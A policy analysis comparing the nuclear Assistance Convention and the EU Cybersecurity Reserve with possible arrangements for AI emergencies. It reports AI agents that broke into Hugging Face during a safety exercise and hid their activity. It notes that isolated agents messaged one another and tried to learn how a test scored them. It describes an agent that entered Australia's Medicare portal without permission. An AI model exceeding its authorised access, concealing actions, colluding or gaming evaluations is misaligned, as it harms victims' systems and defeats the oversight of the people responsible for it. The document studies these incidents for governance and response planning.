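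Access to the plant is still poor. The agency complained in 2025 that restrictions at the site limited what its staff could see and learn, and fighting delayed staff rotations that summer. An emergency team would probably have to use the same route. The need for one is a realistic danger, because the plant had lost all outside power for the ninth time on 4 July 2025 and was relying on a single power line. In 2026, the European Union still called the nuclear situation in Ukraine "highly fragile and precarious" in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

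The Convention's legal terms also fit the site badly. If a foreign engineer injured someone while helping at Zaporizhzhya at Ukraine's request, Ukraine would have to take over the claim under Article 10(2), although it could not have supervised the work. Ukraine would also owe the engineer immunity from arrest, but Russia, whose personnel could arrest him, would not, because it would not be the requesting State. Any government sending a team should therefore want a written undertaking from Russia as well.

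Material aid has the same problem. The IAEA's medical programme serves staff at four nuclear sites, but not at Zaporizhzhya, where working conditions are worst.

### Iran, where nobody answered

Military strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Grossi then told a special session of the IAEA's Board that the IEC had repeatedly tried to contact the Iranian authorities but had received no reply. According to UNN's *IAEA confirms integrity of Iran's nuclear facilities and absence of radiological threat*, which relays an Associated Press story, the conflict had disrupted communications across the country.

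From outside, the agency saw no sign of damage at the Bushehr nuclear power station or the Tehran research reactor, and neighbouring countries measured normal radiation levels. This suggests there had been no large release, but such measurements would not reveal a worker with radiation burns or a small source buried in rubble.

In 2011, the IEC could at least offer Japan its help, but it could not get an offer through to Iran. Even a contact point staffed at all hours is of little use when its telephone doesn't work. Iran's silence might have meant that nothing was wrong, or that officials needed help and had no way to ask for it.

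A state whose communication networks had failed could request help through its permanent mission in Vienna, but the diplomats would still need facts and approval from their capital. A satellite telephone in the regulator's office would be a cheap precaution. The IAEA recommended satellite or internet links for Zaporizhzhya in 2022 for much the same reason.

### Barakah, where the visitors came afterwards

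A drone strike on 17 May 2026 cut external power to a reactor at the Barakah power station in the United Arab Emirates. The government did not seek emergency help under the Convention, but it later invited the IAEA to review the incident. A six-member team finished its visit on 20 October.

Karine Herviou, who heads the agency's nuclear safety department, called this an advisory mission. The experts examined how the operator had responded, how the regulator had supervised it and how the two had communicated, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE’s emergency response to May 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026). She said the operator had managed the incident effectively and kept it from getting worse. She was speaking to the Emirati state news agency on the day the visit ended, so her verdict was early and rather diplomatic.

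The mission does not count as an invocation of the Convention, because the danger had passed months before. The United Arab Emirates may not have needed foreign help, since it has its own teams in RANET and hosted an international emergency exercise with 75 countries in 2021. Japan did much the same after the Tokaimura accident.

Unlike Iran's authorities, the Emirati authorities could have asked for help at any time. The fact that neither country had made a request therefore probably does not mean the same thing in both cases.

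Ukraine appears to be the only state to have publicly made formal requests in 2025 or 2026. Between June and August 2025, it asked for safety equipment for Chornobyl, the Kharkiv institute and the state enterprise that stores radioactive waste. In the same months it made a medical request for masks and potassium iodide tablets, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid. Other governments may have asked in confidence, as Article 6 allows, particularly for a single injured patient.

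## Who helps a state in an AI or cyber emergency in 2026

In June 2026, while the IAEA was still delivering equipment to Ukraine's nuclear sites, Ukraine gained another source of emergency help, for cyberattacks. The Council of the European Union approved its access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). The Reserve is a pool of private companies under contract to respond to serious incidents. It is probably the closest working arrangement to a standing source of technical help in an AI emergency.

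No treaty defines an AI emergency. Here it means an event in which an AI system causes, or threatens to cause soon, serious harm that the affected state cannot contain with its own expertise. If the system has broken into a network, a cyber responder can help without knowing much about AI, by cutting off the access, finding out what the AI reached and restoring the service. If an AI system has disrupted a financial market or helped someone design a pathogen, a cyber responder can help much less.

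### Forty-seven companies on contract

The legal basis for the Reserve is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the member states had already invited the Commission to propose an emergency fund for cybersecurity, according to the preamble reproduced by Lexaris. The first exercise with the Reserve took place four years after that invitation.

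The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the Reserve. ENISA buys the services, assesses each request and replies to it. It can receive requests from:

- the cyber crisis authorities of the member states, and their national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs);
- CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's own institutions, on their behalf;
- countries outside the EU that take part in the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, once they have access to the Reserve.

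Moldova was the first country in the last group to gain access, and Ukraine followed. A hospital or port in a member state has to persuade its national authority or response team to ask ENISA for help. This adds a step, but it means ENISA does not have to choose between two hospitals in the same city.

ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) limits emergency support to incidents that are "significant", "large-scale" or equivalent to large-scale. These categories concern the size of the incident, so a break-in by an AI agent should qualify on the same terms as one by a criminal gang.

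Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, put the number of companies at 47. Each has passed a check on who owns or controls it, according to ENISA. The check looks for control by member states, their nationals or certain other eligible countries. This is reasonable because responders see the internal systems of ministries and power companies. But in an AI emergency, the people who know most about the system may work for its developer, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. A European company could disconnect a victim's network and still be unable to stop an AI agent running on someone else's computers.

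### Who pays, and how fast help comes

The EU pays for help from its Cybersecurity Reserve. According to ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?*, the agency has €36 million over three years from the Digital Europe Programme. A government in trouble therefore doesn't have to negotiate a fee with a company or find out whether a neighbour that helps expects repayment.

The funding is modest, at €12 million a year, or about €440,000 for each of the 27 member states if they shared it equally. Assuming an expert costs €1,500 a day, each state's share would buy just under 300 days of work, or about six weeks for a team of ten.

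States do not all need help at once, so a pool can give one victim far more than an equal share. It works less well if many states need help in the same week. That weakness is more worrying because the most advanced AI capabilities are expected to spread to criminals as openly available models improve, according to a document on AI and cyberattacks published by the Council of the European Union.

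ENISA can convert unused expert days into work on prevention and preparedness, so the EU still gets some value for its money in a year with few incidents. However, days released in the summer to test a railway's defences will not be available for an attack in December.

Contracts signed in advance remove one cause of delay, because nobody has to find a company while a hospital's computers are down. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, calls the providers "ready to intervene", and The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks* says governments can deploy them rapidly, but neither gives a deadline. ENISA must first assess the request, and a company that can start work remotely within hours may need a day or more to put people on site. A government that plans to rely on the Reserve should find out beforehand exactly how long ENISA may take to reply and the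 company may take to arrive.

### An exercise with trains and ports

The EU first tested the Reserve on 10 and 11 June 2026. The exercise simulated attacks on railways and ports that grew into a crisis across Europe, according to Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*. More than 5,000 people from governments, EU bodies and industry took part, as Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reported.

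There appears to be no public record of the Reserve being used in a real incident, but governments may prefer to keep such requests quiet, so it could have been used. An exercise can still reveal that a request form is confusing or that two agencies each expect the other to act. Exercises are easier than real attacks because participants know the date and essential services keep running.

The Council's document describes the EU as entering the age of AI-enabled attacks "equipped" with legal and operational foundations. The law is in place, but it is still unclear whether the companies would reach a victim in time or know what to do about an AI agent.

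### What national response teams do for one another

Most incidents never reach a scheme like the Reserve. A national CSIRT warns organisations about weaknesses, helps victims and talks to its counterparts abroad. Many teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a worldwide association founded in 1990. The EU member states' teams also have their own network, set up under EU law.

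The most common form of help is information. If a team in one country finds that an attack is coming through a company in another country, it can call a colleague there who knows whom to contact. The colleague may also recognise the attack and know how another victim stopped it. This help doesn't require a visa and can arrive within an hour. It depends a good deal on trust between people who have worked together before, so a new team in a small country is likely to get less of it.

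Sending specialists is harder, because a team works first for its own government and will be busy at home during a widespread attack. The Cyber Solidarity Act partly addresses this problem by funding mutual assistance between member states. The funding makes it easier for a government to agree to help, but it doesn't increase the number of specialists.

EU-CyCLONe connects the officials who manage cyber crises for the member states. They sit above the technical teams, which can work out what has happened, and decide whether to close a port or which country gets help first. ENISA also works with this group and the Commission on crisis response, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations*.

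All these arrangements assume that someone can identify a cyber incident and has access to the evidence. In the two best-known AI incidents of 2026, the AI developer held much of the evidence.

### Hugging Face and the investigators of July

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web and running programs. Nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters.

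Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them. A foreign team that arrived on 17 July would presumably have started by looking for a human attacker.

Public explanations of the incident came from OpenAI and two American research organisations: METR, which measures what advanced AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. All three published reports on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

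METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers.

A network specialist working only at Hugging Face could hardly have found this out. OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning, so METR could study them only with the company's cooperation. It is unclear whether OpenAI approached the two organisations or they approached OpenAI. Either way, an outside investigator needs the developer's permission, and a developer with more to hide could refuse or hand over only some of the records.

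METR and Redwood Research also had a different job from an emergency team. Their reports, which appeared more than six weeks after the attack, could help people prevent another one. OpenAI, the only party that could turn the agents off at the source, had the urgent job of stopping them.

### A public mailbox in Canberra

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review its models' past behaviour. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and found an earlier incident in Australia.

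On 18 June, American time, an internal OpenAI agent researching spending on medicine accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

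The incident was therefore not an AI emergency in the sense used here. It is useful because Australia later published nearly a hundred pages of emails and text messages about it, which make the dates of the response unusually clear. The dates below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
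| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident | 5 |

Of these 97 days, 83 passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. Nobody who could have warned Australia noticed the incident for the first 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days while Australia was still unaware.

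The email then went to an address the public uses to report security weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours, until the security team checked the inbox, as it did once a day. A message that a foreign company's AI system has been inside a government server should go to a duty officer, as a request under the Assistance Convention would.

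Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's delay, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). His complaint is fair, but Australia also lost time. Its National Office of Cyber Security, which would help coordinate the response to a more serious incident, learned of this one nine days after the email arrived.

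### The help Australia used

Services Australia's own staff first checked the report and began to secure the systems. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September with help from the agency's penetration testing, in which specialists look for ways to break in. The same day, the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence. The Directorate then helped with a forensic investigation, and the government set up a taskforce to review how it deals with AI-related incidents.

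The technical help the government announced was therefore Australian, and OpenAI offered the evidence that only it could provide. Australia had little reason to ask for a foreign team, because it has a capable national agency, the agent was no longer in the portal, and the damage was small. A country without such an agency might have struggled even to confirm that the email was true.

OpenAI's evidence mattered most for finding out which other sites its agents had visited. The company's review identified activity on several Australian government websites. The government said it knew of three besides the portal, belonging to a national health institute, a state crime statistics office and a state health department. Marles said those visits seemed normal and involved only public information. Australian investigators could search their own systems for traces, but the list of places to search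 came largely from OpenAI, whose agent had caused the problem.

According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October and described new internal controls. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reported that they include compulsory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and changes to criminal law. The government also plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

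A reporting law could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. It would not directly shorten the 54 days before that unless it also required companies to monitor their agents more closely.

### What the AI institutes can add

Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last of the bodies involved to hear of the incident. That may have been an oversight, but it also fits the purpose of such institutes, which governments created mainly to test advanced models and study their risks. Australia belongs to an international network of these institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

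The network's members compare testing methods and have run joint tests of models. In an emergency, an institute that had already tested the model involved might tell another government what the model can do, which safeguards tend to fail and whom to call at the developer. If the developer gave the institute access, it could try to reproduce the model's behaviour in a closed setting while cyber teams dealt with the victim's computer network.

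The network is not based on a treaty, and it was not designed to send teams or make a company hand over records. Most of its members would also need a developer's consent to examine a non-public model, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. A government could ask an institute abroad for advice, but it would have no right to an answer that night.

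No standing arrangement brings together cyber responders, who can contain the damage, and AI institutes, which may understand the model, to help a state that has neither. In the autumn, the United States and China began to discuss how to warn each other about AI incidents, which raised one possible use for the institutes.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the two countries had also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Its next exchange was due by November. China's foreign ministry described both agreements in similar terms, but Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described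 the ministry's one-page statement as "light on details".

The agreement as announced covers only communication. Neither government promised to send experts, share a model's records or help the other repair a damaged system. The agreement is closer to the 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents than to the Assistance Convention.

A warning could still prevent a disaster. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A government under attack from hundreds of agents may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate, so a call explaining the accident would help it more than a repair team the following week.

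The other side might not believe the caller, however, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also have good reason to call it an accident. Technical evidence, such as records of the task the agents had received, would make the explanation more convincing but might reveal secrets about the model. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

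The governments have also not said publicly what counts as an incident. Triolo suggested that one trigger might be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the portal in the Medicare incident had been Chinese, the incident would have justified a call under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutes.

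### The talks in November

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go a little further than a hotline, though shared testing methods help states prepare for an emergency rather than get help during one.

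Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Trump told reporters that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

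Bessent later told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this, so an officer on duty at night cannot look it up, though the agreement may influence the presidents' own decisions.

So the leaders did discuss AI in November, as planned. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or an opening date for the incident channel. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two militaries held their own talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that Trump and Xi were about to meet for a fourth time that year.

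Even when a channel is well staffed, a government can use it to share only what it knows. Triolo pointed out that the United States and China would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had made an urgent call during that week, Washington could have truthfully said that it knew nothing about the attack.

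## Which nuclear arrangements could serve AI emergencies

The channel between Washington and Beijing is for warnings, and neither government has promised to send the other help. Researchers and smaller governments have made proposals that go further. Nobody appears to have proposed an AI version of the Assistance Convention itself, so any account of how its terms would work for AI is inference.

### Proposals for response teams and an agency

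The closest proposal comes from Chatham House, a London research institute. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, so governments should prepare for one. It recommends rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, who would diagnose the threat and help keep it from escalating. The international network of AI safety institutes would host the teams, because its members already test models together and have agreements with leading developers. Chatham House thinks a formal international organisation for crisis response may be feasible later, but not in the current political climate.

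It also recommends that governments draft agreements before they need them. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A full draft existed years before countries adopted the amendment in 2016. The IAEA's 1984 model terms were a nuclear equivalent.

European governments have asked for narrower arrangements. Finland and Estonia called for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary wanted a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of its model, as well as a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November and agreed to return to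 it on 5 February 2027.

Another possible host is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that helps countries set up computer incident response teams. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, suggests extending that work to AI incidents beyond cybersecurity.

In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union proposed exploring an international body that would set and enforce AI standards, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counts 21 countries and notes that the United States and China were not among them. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a body that would set containment standards and keep a registry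 of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Responders could use a registry to learn what had worked before, but someone would still have to restore the victim's computers.

Under the Paris call of 9 November, some developers have promised to give early warnings and to shut down their systems when things go wrong, partly to "formulate collective responses to emerging threats", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

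### The critics of an "IAEA for AI"

In mid-2023, academics, companies and the United Nations Secretary-General, among others, proposed an IAEA for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three main criticisms of the idea. The first is that states do not agree on how dangerous advanced AI is, whereas in 1957 they agreed enough about nuclear energy to found the IAEA. The second is that AI, unlike nuclear material, is intangible software. The third, made by some critics, is that the IAEA itself is a failure. The paper rejects the third criticism, citing assessments that the agency has been remarkably successful at monitoring and at building consensus on inspections.

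*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys further objections, including that private companies are prominent in AI and that institutions move more slowly than the technology. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers such an agency unlikely because the spread of AI is hard to control. But IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* argues that governments can build institutions quickly when they want to, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

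Most of these objections concern inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how IAEA inspectors track nuclear material with accounts, seals and cameras, and nobody can count copies of a program that way. A team that restores a hospital's computers needs permission, evidence and someone to pay, but it doesn't need to count copies. It also doesn't need the whole world to agree about AI's dangers, because the government that calls it already has a problem. The objection about private companies is much harder to answer.

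### Who pays when turning off the model costs more than the rescue

The Convention left the parties to negotiate who would pay for assistance, and outside donors sometimes helped cover larger costs, such as a Peruvian worker's hospital treatment in France and equipment for Ukraine.

AI responders are fairly cheap by comparison. Eight specialists at €1,500 a day each cost €120,000 for ten days, and they need no flights or hotels if they work remotely. Turning off the model may cost far more. A developer that earns €20 million a day from the model would lose €40 million by suspending it for two days, more than 300 times the cost of the responders.

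Access to AI models can be suspended for weeks. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

Article 7's wording would be dangerous in an AI agreement. When help is reimbursable, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires the requesting State to repay "all expenses in connection with the assistance". A developer might argue that these include lost sales, so an AI agreement should exclude them. Otherwise, a country that asks a company to stop attacking it could have to compensate that company.

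Article 7 also requires a helper to consider where an accident originated when deciding whether to charge. For AI, this could become a firm rule that help is free when the system came from the helper's own country. But investigators may not know the origin on the first day. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency* (2024) proposes an emergency fund financed by AI companies, which could cover the first invoices while investigators work out whose system it was.

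Companies that pay for a fund may expect a say in how it is spent, and developers in other countries may not contribute. Public money avoids the first problem, and the EU already uses it for its Cybersecurity Reserve. A smaller group of states could start by publishing daily rates and promising, say, the first ten days free.

### A shield for the people who caused the harm

Foreign doctors went to countries that had rejected some or all of the rules protecting helpers, but they mostly gave advice. An AI responder may have to log into a hospital's servers, delete programs and restart systems that patients depend on, and entering a computer without authority is a crime in many countries. Helpers in an AI emergency probably need legal protection more than the doctors did.

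The nuclear rules would fit remote work imperfectly. Article 8 protects people whom the requesting State has been told about and has accepted, but a remote team changes shifts during the night, so the State should accept the whole roster in advance. Article 10(2) covers only damage in the requesting State's territory or in another area under its control. If a responder cuts off a server that the agents are using in a third country, and a clinic there loses its records, the requesting State would owe nothing under that paragraph. The third country might also prosecute the responder. Responders should leave foreign servers alone unless the host country agrees, even though waiting for its answer will sometimes let the agents continue.

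A much more awkward problem is that the best-informed helper may be the developer whose agents caused the emergency. American experts helped Brazil after the Goiânia accident, although the IAEA believed that an American laboratory had made the source. This was easy to accept because the laboratory had not abandoned the source in an empty clinic. An AI developer, however, may still be running the agents that are doing the damage, and it seems unfair to ask the victim to protect that company from lawsuits in return for help repairing it.

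Article 10 is less unfair than this suggests. It applies to damage done in the course of the assistance, so it would not excuse the original attack, and it leaves claims under other laws intact. But it could be hard to tell whether the attack or the rescue caused the damage. If records disappear after the agents have been in a system for two days and the developer's engineers have been in it for two hours, the developer has a good reason to blame its own engineers, because the victim state would then have to pay.

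An AI agreement should therefore give no indemnity to the company whose system caused the emergency. It should also require responders to copy the activity logs before they change anything. Without indemnity, the company may refuse to help. But it already faces claims for the original harm, and these grow while the systems are down, so it has its own reasons to cooperate.

Companies will also worry that offering help looks like an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI addresses a similar fear about reporting. Under the code, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a company that reports a serious incident does not admit wrongdoing by doing so. The same principle could apply to a company that sends engineers.

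### A register that has to include companies

The IAEA has often found doctors and hospitals without using a register. RANET seems to help most when a country needs many things at once, as Ukraine did, or needs a skill that few people have.

In an AI emergency, the scarcest expertise may be knowledge of one company's unreleased model. According to Chatham House, private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. A register of government laboratories would list people who can investigate an attack, but everyone able to explain it might work for the developer.

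Under RANET's rule, a company need not lend the equipment its government has registered. If an AI register copied that rule, the victim of an emergency would get help only if both the developer and its government were willing. The American directive to Anthropic shows how quickly a government can cut off foreigners' access to a model, presumably including that of responders who were using it.

Contracts are a partial solution. The companies in the EU's Reserve have already agreed to work for whoever ENISA approves, and a developer could sign a similar contract that sets a deadline, in hours, for suspending an agent and handing over its logs. The contract would be much less useful unless the developer's government promised not to block the work, except perhaps for narrow reasons of national security.

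A register should also list people who don't work for the developers. METR and Redwood Research were able to study the Hugging Face attack, and the AI safety institutes have tested many models. At the meeting on the Paris call, the British prime minister proposed mobilising the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). He does not seem to have had emergencies particularly in mind, but they would call for the same people.

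The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that China suddenly realised its open-source AI posed a greater threat than it had thought, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). No company can switch off a copy of an openly released model that someone else is running, but any competent laboratory can examine the model without asking permission. A register should therefore include laboratories that can study an open model at short notice.

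Entries in an AI register would become outdated sooner than those in RANET. Caesium-137 behaves as it did in 1987, but a developer may replace an AI model within six months of a specialist testing it. States check their RANET entries at least every two years, while an AI register would need checking every few months.

For membership, Chatham House suggests building on groups whose members already trust each other, such as the EU, the G7 or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. This is probably the fastest way to start, but it would leave out many countries with the least expertise. The ITU already works with a wider range of countries, although it has no roster of AI specialists to send. A small group could maintain the register and let any country search it, much as the IAEA helps states that have registered no capabilities of their own.

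### Weights and security flaws

Nuclear responders also handle confidential material, such as patients' records and the plans of damaged plants. But an AI developer's most valuable secret, the numbers that make up a trained model (its weights), fits on a few disks, and nobody can undo a leak. Details of a security flaw are worse in one respect, because an intelligence service that learns of one while helping a hospital could use it against someone else.

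For these reasons, some governments and companies will refuse help or share too little. In most cases, though, responders need to know what task the agents had, which accounts they used and where else they went, and can work without the weights. The developer can run tests on its own machines, send the results and answer questions from responders in another country. This arrangement relies on the developer's honesty, so an independent evaluator should be able to check the answers on site.

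Article 6 allows confidential information to be used only for the agreed assistance. If a helper discovers that its own country's hospitals run the same faulty software as the country it is assisting, a strict reading would prevent it from warning them. An AI clause should let helpers warn other potential victims after a short delay, without naming the country that asked for help. Hungary's idea of clearing evaluators in advance would save time, since a background check can take months.

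### Someone who answers at night

In the nuclear cases with known dates, the first team usually arrived or set out within a few days of the request. A point of contact with authority to make requests and accept offers can save time at this stage. Such a contact is also needed for AI emergencies. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about the Medicare portal, the message spent almost 36 hours in a public mailbox.

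Many EU governments have been slow to name an authority for AI even with a legal deadline. In November 2026, more than a year after the deadline, 16 of the 27 EU countries still had no fully approved national authority to enforce the AI Act, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. Ten had made a provisional choice and six had made none. One of the six was Hungary, which was asking for a network of national contact points. An enforcement authority differs from an emergency desk, but the delay suggests that governments could be slow to set up the latter too.

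The cheapest option is to use the cyber response teams that many countries already have. The criteria for rating countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether the national team belongs to an international emergency network and whether the country has joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. The team's duty officer would also need written authority to ask for foreign help and to accept it up to a spending limit. Developers need their own duty desk, staffed by someone who can suspend an AI agent without first getting the chief executive's approval.

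A good contact point still doesn't solve the problem of speed. The United Nations scientific panel on AI says a failure in one system can spread rapidly across organisations and borders, as reported in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. If agents can disable a hospital's network in twenty minutes, a foreign expert who joins a call two hours later will be too late to stop the attack.

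The objection is correct about those first minutes, and no assistance treaty will change that. The hospital has to be able to disconnect itself, and the developer needs controls that stop an agent automatically. Chatham House recommends "circuit breakers", which trip when a model produces certain dangerous outputs, and switches that shut a system down. But many emergencies will last longer than twenty minutes. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and rebuilding a damaged system can take weeks. The 1984 nuclear guidelines also assumed that local staff would manage the first hours alone.

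Remote support could make up most of the help in an AI emergency. In nuclear emergencies it was a useful extra, mainly for laboratory work and calculations. Remote analysts don't need visas and can start as soon as the legal terms are agreed, so governments gain a lot by settling those terms beforehand. Chatham House suggests discussing draft terms informally at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, which is next due to meet in May 2027.

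### No equivalent of the gray

A doctor in Lima can tell a colleague in Paris that a patient has received four gray of radiation, and both know roughly what to expect, but AI incidents have no comparable unit. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and existing laws give poor guidance on this.

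Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to write better criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their framework uses eight criteria to reach one of three results: "escalate" when a case requires international coordination, "alert" when it warrants shared information or extra capacity, and "discard". Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, trigger escalation before anyone has shown harm. Of the ten incidents they tested, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

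The test exposed gaps in how people score severity. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots never reached level 4 of 5 in any single category, although regulators had treated them as severe. Gomez and colleagues also criticise California's law because its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, misses serious incidents on a smaller scale. EU rules for financial firms use lower limits that a duty officer could check, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

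This objection is weaker against assistance than against compulsory reporting. The Convention never defined a radiological emergency, but states still asked for help. A government can judge for itself whether it can cope. A threshold is necessary only when crossing it triggers an obligation, such as providing free help or suspending a model. Even then, a rough test may be enough, such as whether a hospital, power grid or payment system has been down for six hours, which two officials can establish over the telephone.

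### Twelve hospitals in State B

In a hypothetical case, a company in State A is testing AI agents. The agents escape their test environment and, at 02:00 on a Saturday, disable the laboratory and appointment systems of 12 hospitals in State B. B has a small cyber team that has never investigated an AI agent. B asks for help from State C, which has an AI institute and many responders.

Without an agreement, B's duty officer rings a counterpart in C whom she met at a conference. He gives her some good advice at once, but he can't tell whether she is authorised to accept a team. His lawyers want to know who pays and whether his staff might break B's computer crime law. Meanwhile, B has traced the traffic to the company in A and written to the company's public security address, where nobody reads the message until Monday.

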